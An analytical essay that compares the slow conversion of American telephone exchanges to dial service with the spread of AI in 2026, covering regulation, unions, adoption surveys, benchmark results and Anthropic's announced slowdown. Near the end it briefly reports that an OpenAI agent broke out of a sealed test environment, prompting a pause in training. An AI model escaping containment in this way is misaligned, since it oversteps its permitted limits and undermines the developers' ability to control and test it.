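| Telephone plant and working assets | $73,012 | $105,715 | $58,030 | $80,370 |
| Return on those assets | −3.5% | 1.7% | −0.4% | 3.8% |

The company was losing money on manual service in both towns. It expected dial service to let it serve more telephones and charge more for each, with little or no reduction in its total expenses. In Los Banos the rate increase would bring in about $1,170 a year from existing subscribers, more than a third of the expected improvement.

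The commissioners checked that the new rates matched those of similar dial exchanges and that most subscribers were in favor. Their two decisions contain no discussion of the operators who would lose work, although a manager told them that some operators would stay in Los Banos. They handled smaller matters without a hearing. In another order, the California Railroad Commission (1939) let Pacific Telephone waive its usual charge for changing a subscriber's type of telephone during a conversion.

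Independent companies also needed a commission's approval for their rates, but did not always wait for it before converting. The Evans Telephone Company applied to the California Public Utilities Commission (1953) for higher rates in Patterson, finished converting the exchange in March 1953, and got its hearing two months later. Kentucky's commission had more control over conversions. A court opinion by Cullen describes the small Mt. Vernon Telephone Company's application for a certificate of public convenience and necessity, an official finding that the public needs a project, to authorize its conversion.

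In 1955, the Florida Public Service Commission ordered an independent company to convert its exchange "with all due diligence" and to report on its progress (*In re Crescent City Telephone Service*). The company and the town council had already agreed that 18 months was a reasonable time. The commissioners wrote that the exchange should convert in "not less than" 18 months, which literally forbids finishing early, but they presumably meant 18 months as a deadline.

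Regulators came closest to restraining a dial system in Johnstown, Pennsylvania, in a dispute that ended with the Pennsylvania Superior Court's *Pennsylvania Telephone Corp. v. Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission* (1943). An independent company had bought Bell's Johnstown business in 1938, merged it with its own and installed dial equipment. From April 1939 the equipment cut off most local calls after six to eight minutes, with a warning tone a minute before. Shorter calls needed fewer trunks and switches, which saved the company $219,000. Subscribers complained, and the state commission ordered the company to stop. The commission later narrowed the order to subscribers with individual lines, because the company could not get enough equipment in wartime to lift the limit on shared lines.

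The court reversed the order, holding that the commission had "overstepped the bounds of proper regulation and assumed the role of manager." The majority accepted the company's evidence that the device improved service and that only 3 percent of the people it cut off needed to dial again. Judge Rhodes dissented, arguing that the company had limited its service without notice and without lowering its rates, and that this was a matter of public concern. The commission never objected to the dial itself. If it had tried to postpone a conversion to protect operators' jobs, Pennsylvania's courts would probably have raised the same objection, since they confined it to judging whether rates, service and facilities were fair.

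Feigenbaum and Gross found that a city's state, taken alone, explains only 4 percent of the variation in whether it converted by 1940 and 5 percent of the variation in when it did. City size explains several times as much. This suggests that cities in states with strict commissions did not convert much later than similar cities in lenient states. The comparison would miss a delay that every state imposed equally, and companies may not have applied where they expected a refusal.

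### Whether regulated prices favored the dial

Commissions had more influence over whether automation paid. Under rate-of-return regulation, they let a company collect enough to recover its costs and earn a set percentage on its investment:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × invested capital)

The telephone company recovers operators' wages from customers as an operating cost but earns no return on them. Equipment counts as invested capital, so the company recovers the purchase price through depreciation and also earns a return on the equipment every year.

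In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that a company under this rule will use too much capital whenever its allowed return is higher than its cost of capital. Suppose, with invented figures, that a telephone company spends $6 million on dial equipment, regulators allow a return of 7 percent, and the company can raise the money at 5.5 percent. It collects $420,000 a year on the equipment and pays $330,000 a year to finance it, which leaves $90,000 a year in profit above the cost of capital.

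That profit can lead a regulated company to buy a machine that costs more than it saves. If the equipment lasts 20 years, depreciation adds $300,000 a year, bringing the machine's true cost to $630,000 in the first year. If it saves only $600,000 in wages, an unregulated company would keep its operators. The regulated company would convert and gain $90,000, while customers would pay $720,000 for work that used to cost them $600,000. Of the extra $120,000, the owners would receive $90,000, and the other $30,000 would be wasted.

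In Averch and Johnson's model, an unregulated company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar of it brings in just enough each year to cover the cost of capital, r. A regulated company with an allowed return of s continues until the last dollar brings in only

r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

where λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1, is the amount by which profit would rise if regulators let the company earn one more dollar. With the percentages above and λ at 0.5, the company would accept equipment that brought in only 4 percent. The effect disappears when s equals r. When regulators allow too little, it reverses. At an allowed return of 5 percent, the company in the example would lose $30,000 a year on its new equipment.

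The opposing view is that a regulated monopoly has little reason to cut costs, because the formula lowers its allowed revenue by a dollar for every dollar it saves in wages. In practice the company keeps the saving until regulators next review its rates, so it has some incentive, though less than a competitive firm. The argument is strong for most ways of saving money, such as better operator training. The dial was unusual because it saved wages by adding capital, so the company had something to gain even if it passed the whole wage saving on to customers.

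Feigenbaum and Gross think that regulation on balance favored the dial. They found newspaper reports of rate increases at cutovers, one of them "because of added expense of the dial system." They also draw on Milton Mueller, who showed that AT&T could exploit having two sets of regulators. Local and long-distance calls used much of the same equipment, so the company assigned more of the shared cost to the states and used it to justify higher local rates. But rates could rise only so far, because increases discouraged new subscribers and state regulators disliked looking too generous. If its profit per call was fixed, Bell could earn more only by handling more calls, and for that it had to relieve the crowding at its switchboards.

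The Davis and Los Banos figures fit this reasoning only loosely. The expected return of 1.7 percent in Davis was far too low to encourage needless spending. But the commissioners set the town's rates by comparison with other exchanges, so the company might have earned more elsewhere on the same rates. A larger problem is that, by Averch and Johnson's argument, Bell should have rushed to automate, but it took 59 years. Either the incentive was weak, or the cost of converting small exchanges outweighed it. Either way, regulated prices do not explain why the dial spread so slowly.

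### Congress and public complaint

In the spring of 1930 Senator Carter Glass of Virginia proposed to remove every dial telephone from the Senate's side of the Capitol and from its office building within 30 days. He complained in his resolution that dial telephones were harder to use, did not speed up calls, and forced senators "to perform the duties of telephone operators." The Senate passed it without objection on May 22. When Clarence Dill of Washington asked why it did not cover the whole District of Columbia, Glass said he hoped the telephone company would take the hint.

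Some younger senators liked the dial. A day before the removal date, Millard Tydings of Maryland proposed letting each senator choose, but the dial's opponents blocked him. The telephone company had pressed for an all-dial system but admitted that it could supply telephones that worked both ways. The Senate accepted these, while the rest of Washington kept its dials. *An Era of Investigations*, a chronology of Senate history, lists the episode under June 25, 1930. The resolution protected the senators' convenience and did not address the operators' jobs.

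Other complaints were about what subscribers lost when operators were replaced. The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *House Bill 1153* (1935) would have required companies to give dial subscribers meters that counted their calls. As late as 1964, when Pacific Telephone was replacing exchange names with digits, opponents told the California Public Utilities Commission (1964) that the company needed a formal order and public hearings first. They also wanted lower rates, arguing that subscribers were doing work that machines should do. These people were asking for better terms, and the telephone companies adopted all-number dialing anyway.

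Job losses became a political issue in the Depression. In March 1932 Science News published *Dial Telephones Add Almost Seventy Thousand to Jobless*. The figure almost certainly came from a Bureau of Labor Statistics study published a month earlier, which had estimated the number of jobs Bell no longer needed to fill, not the number of women out of work.

More newspaper stories and government reports followed, and then congressional hearings around 1940. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, AT&T's executives faced representatives of the operators' unions at the hearings. One witness, Sullivan, warned that in a few years telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized," but Bell took another 38 years to finish. Congress passed no law to slow the conversion.

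Federal regulators were more worried that Bell moved too slowly. In 1938, Paul Walker of the Federal Communications Commission accused the company of holding back improvements and recommended cutting telephone rates by 25 percent. According to Time, he wanted the commission to have more control over AT&T than any agency had ever had over an American industry in peacetime. If he had won, Bell would probably have faced pressure to introduce new equipment sooner.

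### The operators' unions

*Labor Unions and Telephone Operators* (2007), a review of four histories, traces the operators' first strong union to Boston. Women there organized against the companies' strict routines, with help from local unions and from middle-class reformers in the Women's Trade Union League. The movement spread through New England and then across the country. In April 1919, while the Post Office still ran the telephone system under a wartime arrangement, New England's operators went on strike for six days and won higher pay. Nearly every call then needed an operator, so a strike could shut down most of a city's telephone service.

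Stephen Norwood, one of the historians in the review, argues that Bell brought in the dial partly to break this union. The timing weakens his argument, since AT&T's engineers had recommended the dial for large cities in 1917, two years before the strikes. The strikes may still have persuaded some local managers to follow that advice sooner.

The union tried to stop the dial by insisting that subscribers could not dial their own numbers. If that failed, it wanted shorter hours to spread the remaining work among more women. Shorter hours could have saved only some of the jobs, because a converted exchange needed about a third as many operators. Keeping all of them would have meant cutting a 48-hour week to 16 hours, with either a very large pay cut or no saving for the company. The operators struck over the dial in 1923 and lost badly. The defeat destroyed the union, and AT&T set up management-controlled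 company unions to keep independent ones out.

Even so, cities whose operators had unionized by 1920 were more likely than others to have converted by 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross's 2024 estimate of the gap is 8.6 percentage points, slightly below their earlier one. Its standard error is 3.6 points, so the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 16 points. Cities that had seen a strike were also more likely to convert, and unionized cities that converted did so almost two years earlier than others, but neither result is statistically significant.

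Managers may have converted unionized cities to dial first to get rid of the union. But operators may also have organized where exchanges were busiest and most short of staff, and those exchanges were the most likely to be converted anyway. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that unions mattered much after company unions replaced them.

Federal law banned company unions in 1935, and Bell's became independent. They formed the National Federation of Telephone Workers, a loose alliance whose member unions could each sign their own contracts. One strong local, a Washington operators' union led by Mary Gannon, had more than 3,000 members, mostly women, and campaigned for equal pay and a stronger national organization, according to Washington Area Spark. In April 1947 about 350,000 telephone workers, most of them women, went on strike nationwide. AT&T coordinated its side nationally but dealt with the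 unions separately, and after several weeks they began settling one by one.

Dial telephones had already taken away much of the strikers' power to stop service. Roughly six in ten Bell telephones were on dial, and local calls between them went through without an operator. Strikers could still disrupt manual exchanges and long-distance calls, though supervisors handled some of those. Dial exchanges now depended most on the men who maintained them, but a short strike might end before enough equipment broke down to disrupt service.

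The federation reorganized that year as the more centralized Communications Workers of America. According to *Labor Unions and Telephone Operators*, skilled men tended to dominate the union, and it accepted new machinery as progress. Those men had less to fear from the dial because conversion created work for them. Venus Green credits the union with some attempts to win compensation or other jobs for displaced workers. By then the union was bargaining over the consequences of automation and leaving its speed to the company.

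### What Bell's control cost other people

Bell could convert a whole city in one night partly because it owned nearly all the telephones and could replace them. Farmers who owned their telephones had to arrange to have dials fitted, and in Davis the company arranged for this to cost no more than $3 a telephone. To keep this control, Bell's companies filed rules with regulators that barred subscribers from attaching anything the company had not supplied.

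The Hush-a-Phone was a plastic cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece to keep other people in the room from hearing the conversation. It had no electrical connection to the network, but AT&T told sellers and customers that it broke the rules. The manufacturer complained to the Federal Communications Commission in 1948, and the commission sided with AT&T. In 1956 a federal appeals court overruled the commission, holding that subscribers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental."

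AT&T then applied the ruling narrowly. In 1959 Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, began selling the Carterfone, a cradle that held a telephone handset and passed the sound to and from a two-way radio. It let people in places such as oil fields talk to callers on the telephone network. AT&T threatened to cut off customers who used it. Carter sued, the court sent the question to the commission, and in 1968 the commission struck down the ban because the device did not harm the network.

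Bell's rule had a reasonable basis, since a faulty device could send false signals into a shared exchange, and a network with one owner was easier to test and convert. But Bell was judging the safety of devices that competed with its own, and for decades regulators accepted its judgment. After the Carterfone decision, AT&T required customers to rent a protective connector for other companies' equipment. In the late 1970s the commission replaced that requirement with a public registration system, under which anyone could sell a telephone, an answering machine or a modem that passed its technical tests.

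## What sets the speed of AI deployment

Regulators and unions did little to slow the switch to dial telephones, so Bell's pace depended on installation, interdependence between tasks, the size of each town, technical progress and teaching subscribers to dial. Companies that sell AI have largely avoided having to install equipment and teach customers, and their products are improving much faster than automatic switches did. But a business that wants to automate a whole job still has to change the tasks around it and cope with machines that fail unpredictably.

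### How many people and businesses use AI

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, less than four years after it released ChatGPT. Bell took 11 years to put dial service on 32 percent of its telephones.

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share at 17.3 percent in November 2025 and 24.6 percent in early October 2026. The Bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 percent of firms, accounting for 32 percent of employment, used AI last winter.

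Other surveys give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares the Census figures with figures from the consulting firm McKinsey and from Ramp, a payments company that can see which of its customers pay for AI.

| Source | Period | What counts as use | Share |
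|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, in Kent Applied | Early October 2026 | A US business used AI in any function in the last two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, in Benaich | September 2026 | A US business in Ramp's sample paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Published February 2026 | An executive reports that the firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, in Benaich | May–June 2026 | A respondent reports regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

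In the Census figure, a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, and Ramp's customers probably buy new software earlier than most companies. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses Ramp's data to report that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, but that figure holds only for businesses like those in the sample.

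None of these figures measures how much work AI does. More than two-thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but for only 1.5 hours a week on average, or about 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. A dial exchange, by contrast, eliminated about two-thirds of its operators' jobs.

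The Census series is the best guide to the trend, but the Bureau has changed its question twice. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of businesses said they used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10 percent did in late 2025. When the Bureau then asked about use in any business function, the figure jumped to about 18 percent. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that on October 19, 2026, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. Only the results between those two changes are comparable, and they show a rise of about 7 points in 11 months.

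Businesses have predicted their own AI use fairly well. In a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper described by TechInformed, over 20 percent of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months. Just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. A Federal Reserve (2026) note shows a similar match for early 2025. Since then, use seems to have run slightly ahead of plans. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23 percent of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to use AI within six months.

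### Installation and the customers' training

Bell typically spent two to three years preparing each exchange. An AI company runs its model in data centers and sends the output over connections that customers already have. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the company's new model would be available to selected organizations on the first day and to all paying ChatGPT subscribers within days. Data centers take years to build, but each one can serve customers anywhere, so the company does not need one in each town.

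Customers need little training either. Bell's employees sat with subscribers while they practiced dialing, but people can type a request to a chatbot in their own words. They can also start without waiting for their employer or neighborhood to convert. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, for work in November 2025. Only about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI by the end of that year.

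People have to learn when to distrust an AI model's answers. A caller who misdialed usually found out within seconds, but a model's mistake in a contract or medical summary may look the same as a correct answer.

A company that wants AI to do more than answer employees' questions has to connect the model to its records, decide what the model may change, and supply knowledge that experienced staff have never written down. AI companies are trying to shorten this installation work by having agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, operate ordinary software through the screen as a person would. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms and update customer records this way. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of such computer use, it scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and about 75 minutes for OpenAI's previous model.

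An AI agent that uses a company's old software resembles the semi-automatic switching that AT&T's chief engineer preferred in 1910. It is easy to introduce, but at 72.6 percent it still needs someone to check its work. A better model could remove most of that checking without changing the company's software, whereas Bell could not have removed the operator without giving every subscriber a dial.

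### The smallest business worth converting

If AI had a minimum profitable size, as the dial did, small businesses would be far behind large ones. Willison averaged the last six Census surveys up to early October 2026:

| Employees | Share of businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

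The largest businesses are less than twice as likely to use AI as the smallest, and among those with fewer than 50 employees, size makes little difference. City size had a much larger effect on the spread of dial telephones.

The table probably understates the advantage of size, because it counts one owner using a chatbot the same as a department that has rebuilt its work around AI. Large companies seem to be counting something more organized than use by individual employees. If about 41 percent of individuals use AI for work, nearly every company with 250 employees has some who do, yet six in ten such companies said they did not use it.

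As with switchboards, having AI take over a process saves a company money only above a minimum volume. Suppose a person handles a customer's request in eight minutes, at a cost of $4, and that AI could handle it by processing 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) of input and 3,000 of output. At the prices of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, each request would cost 52 cents. If connecting AI to the company's systems and maintaining the connection costs $100,000 a year, the company needs about 28,700 requests a year to break even.

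Anthropic's previous model cost $10 and $50 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). At those prices the company would have needed about 29,900 requests, so a 20 percent price cut lowers the minimum size by only 4 percent. Halving the connection cost would halve the minimum size. All the figures in this example except the token prices are invented, but for short tasks, cheaper integration is likely to bring in more small businesses than cheaper models.

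Longer tasks can cost more to automate because an agent may process far more tokens. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. A large company doing thousands of these tasks gains nothing from its size, because each task is worth less than it would cost to run the model on it. The company can use a cheaper model if one is good enough.

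### How fast the models improve

Automatic switches improved slowly after their early years, while AI models are still improving rapidly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often judges rate AI agents' work on real freelance projects as at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

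Freelance projects are a favorable test in one respect, because the client has already separated the work from the rest of the business and described what the result should be. Much of the work inside a company has not been prepared in this way.

Epoch AI, a research group, instead tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, that Epoch gave to six models. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65 percent in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had reached about 82 percent. None of the six models in that round met Epoch's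 standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models worked at a contractor's level in analyzing a data center.

A 17-point rise between two rounds of testing a few weeks apart is very fast. But an employee may still need to find the errors in a research article that is 82 percent right. In the research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so they would be poor at checking their own output.

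Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks AI agents' reliability is improving much more slowly than their ability. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk given in July, Narayanan (2026) reports that his team measured agents on four qualities: whether they get the same result every time, cope with small changes in their surroundings, can tell that they have failed, and avoid failures that do lasting damage. Over about 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The measurements do not cover models released since the talk.

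### Whether reorganizing work will take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly. They call AI "normal" in the sense that it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the economy greatly but over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn readers against adopting their view just because a new model disappoints. Their argument allows for rapid progress in the laboratory and concerns how quickly AI spreads afterward.

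Narayanan believes that existing models could already transform the economy and that the obstacles lie outside the laboratory: unreliable agents, old computer systems, unwritten professional knowledge, and rules that forbid some uses. Removing them might take a couple of decades, and no single model release would do it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect "the speed of human and organizational change" to limit how fast society changes. They would ease some obstacles, for example by looking for ways to speed up drug trials, because a model that finds new drugs quickly is of limited use if each trial still takes years.

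Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, and the economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call such changes complementary investments in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms pay for new processes and training years before the benefits arrive, so productivity can look disappointing at first even when the technology is working.

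One argument for faster change is that AI, unlike an electric motor, can help redesign the workplace that adopts it. An AI agent can write the program that connects two old systems, turn a department's past decisions into a manual, and test the result. Anthropic says that Fable and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and the difficulty of migration is one reason companies stay on old systems. Mowshowitz, a commentator who expects rapid progress, thinks AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if current trends continue, though he adds that it might not (*AI #195*, 2026). *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a rebuttal of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that they don't mean to play down AI's impact but disagrees with where their argument leads.

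AI companies' own engineers are the best evidence of what happens when people are eager to reorganize their work. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's October report on the company's securities filing. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Narayanan's account of software work. He divides it into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility. He estimates that writing code was about a third of the work and argues that AI is not compressing the rest. If so, an engineer could finish at most 1.5 times as much even if writing code took no time. To contribute 45 times as much code, an engineer must spend about 2 percent as long on each line as before,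 so the time spent per line on deciding and delivering must have fallen at least 30-fold.

This is probably partly because lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, since AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. But AI must also have taken over some of the planning and checking. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated from its models' own ratings that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Even at Anthropic, people led about three-quarters of that work while AI wrote nearly all the code.

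Anthropic's staff know the tools well and can quickly test whether a program runs, whereas a hospital or an insurer has older systems, and its staff may take months to discover a bad decision. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, but notes that in most jobs using a computer is just one task among many.

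The dispute therefore depends on how much of the reorganizing is computer work. Agents can increasingly connect systems, move data and draft procedures, but they can't make a hospital's doctors trust a new procedure or decide who pays when it goes wrong. The evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that businesses change more slowly than models improve, but their estimate of decades is based on older technologies that could not do any of the reorganizing. Companies that mainly handle information could change in a few years, and the rest would take longer.

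### Customer support as a test case

Customer support is a useful job for trying out Feigenbaum and Gross's model of interdependence, because almost every request involves talking with the customer while the other tasks vary. A late parcel, a refund and a locked account each require a different action in a different system.

Suppose a request takes a person eight minutes, four for the conversation and four for checking the order, approving the refund or updating the record. A company lets AI hold the conversation but keeps people for everything else. The person who takes over needs five minutes to read the exchange and recheck the facts, so each request now takes nine minutes of staff time. In the model's terms, the five lost minutes are beta and the four saved minutes are half of alpha. The half-automated department is worse off than before, as was the telephone company that automated only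 switching.

If the company automated every task, it would have to connect the AI to its order, payment and account systems and write out the rules staff apply from experience, such as when to refund a loyal customer after the deadline. These are the complementary investments the economists describe.

A support department also has an option that Bell mostly lacked, which is to divide the work by request. It can let AI deal completely with password resets and leave the rest to people. If AI finishes a share s of requests by itself and a person takes over the others after a handover of h minutes, the average staff time is (1 − s)(4 + h) minutes:

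| Share of requests AI finishes alone | Staff minutes per request, 5-minute handover | Staff minutes per request, 1-minute handover |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| 25% | 6.75 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 1.25 |

Even with the long handover, the company saves staff time once AI finishes more than about 11 percent of requests. Interdependence is therefore probably a weaker obstacle to AI than it was to the dial, at least in jobs made up of many separate requests. It should be a stronger obstacle in work whose parts depend on each other, such as planning a building.

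This assumes that AI finishes its share correctly. Suppose an agent is right 70 percent of the time and repairing a mistake takes 30 minutes. If it always succeeds with the same kinds of request, the company can send it only those and give the other 30 percent to staff after a five-minute handover. The average request then takes 2.7 minutes of staff time, a saving of two-thirds. If the agent fails at random, the company cannot tell in advance which requests to withhold. When the agent handles them all, repairs take an average of 9 minutes per request, more than the original 8. Narayanan complains that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes between these two cases.

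Several measurements would show the constraint loosening. Support departments could report the staff time spent on each request, including repairs and repeat calls, to show whether automated conversations save work or just move it. Agents' consistency would start rising as quickly as their accuracy, companies would connect new agents to their records in weeks instead of months, and small firms would begin automating whole processes.

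National surveys could also detect the same change. The Census Bureau's supplement already covers which business functions use AI, so it could show whether firms are moving from one isolated use to several connected ones. If reorganization is speeding up, the share of executives who see no effect on productivity, now nine in ten, should fall within a year or two. If most businesses use AI by then and the executives' answers have not changed, the evidence will strongly favor Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

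## Who could set a slower pace for AI

If better models and cheaper integration gradually remove the obstacles that now slow businesses, AI will spread slowly only if somebody holds it back. The Bell System could have slowed the change to dial service, though nothing in the record suggests that it ever delayed a conversion to spare its operators. Its managers decided which exchanges to convert and when, and subscribers had to accept the date. Nobody has that much control over AI, but companies, governments and unions can each delay part of the process, such as the training of a model or the introduction of AI in one city.

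### What Bell controlled

Four features of Bell's position let it choose the order and the dates of its conversions:

| | Bell System | AI industry in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | One group ran 79% of American telephones by the early 1930s | At least five American companies and several Chinese ones build leading models |
| Territory | A subscriber had no other local telephone company | A customer can change suppliers the same day |
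| Equipment | Bell's own subsidiary, Western Electric, made it | Most laboratories depend on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia sells to their rivals too |
| Costs | Regulators let Bell recover them through its rates | Investors carry them, with no guaranteed return |

Exclusive territories probably did more than common ownership to let Bell automate slowly, since local managers chose the dates. Lowell got dial service 14 years after Lawrence, and nobody else could sell it to Lowell's subscribers in the meantime. If Anthropic kept its best model from insurers in Lowell, they could buy one from OpenAI or Google the same day. AI companies today are in a position closer to Bell's in 1907, when independent companies had half the market and could offer the dial in cities where Bell refused to.

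Laboratories that agreed to slow down could also withhold new models without being able to withdraw those they had already published. Several Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers. In November 2026 The Record described a report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using such models. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years.

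Nvidia's position looks most like Western Electric's, since most laboratories would struggle without its chips. But Western Electric belonged to AT&T, which set the schedule, whereas Nvidia earns more when every laboratory builds faster. A government could use the laboratories' dependence on chips to slow them down, and the United States already uses it against China.

Waiting also cost Bell little, because it could leave an old switchboard running in a small town and still recover the operators' wages from its customers. An AI company that waits keeps paying for chips and staff while its customers look for other providers.

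Finally, Bell installed and ran its own equipment. With AI, thousands of separate firms decide whether to hand a job to a model, and their employees often start using one before the firm has decided. Anyone who wanted to slow the spread of AI through offices would have to persuade or compel all of these firms and employees.

### What one laboratory can delay

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, and the White House pushed back.

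In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced at the end of November steps that Anthropic would take on its own. It has delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

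The six-week delay in training has received the most attention, including from ABC News in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but it may matter the least. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Using that model, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so its staff will presumably start the run in January with better methods than they had in November.

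Lifland expects more from waiting periods. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days before it could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's median estimates, which he calls highly uncertain, are:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
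| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait can cause a four-week delay because it recurs. Each model helps build the next, so a delay to one also pushes back those that follow. The estimates assume that the wait lasts throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, though Anthropic has promised only an experiment. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that a law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he admits is generous.

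Competition limits how long a laboratory can wait. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic gives up much less of its research lead than that, and mainly loses six weeks of selling the next model.

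Outsiders also have trouble checking a delay. Archimedes, a commenter on the same post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody inside the company would expose such a trick. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee, who could see whether a training run had started, but nothing Amodei has announced would let them stop one.

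David Karpf, a critic of the industry, thinks this gap is fatal. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's account of the danger but argues that a company's moral concerns and its commercial interests cannot align. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf replies that banks obey supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't.

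Even so, two leading laboratories have stopped important work for a time. OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because one of its agents had broken out of a sealed test environment. The company says it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Each company decided for itself when to resume.

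Pausing general release is the only one of Anthropic's three steps that delays deployment to ordinary customers. Those customers can turn to a competitor in the meantime. If Amodei's estimate of how far Chinese developers lag is right, a comparable Chinese model would arrive within about a year, perhaps with downloadable weights. Anthropic can also keep using the withheld model, which may give its employees an advantage over everyone else.

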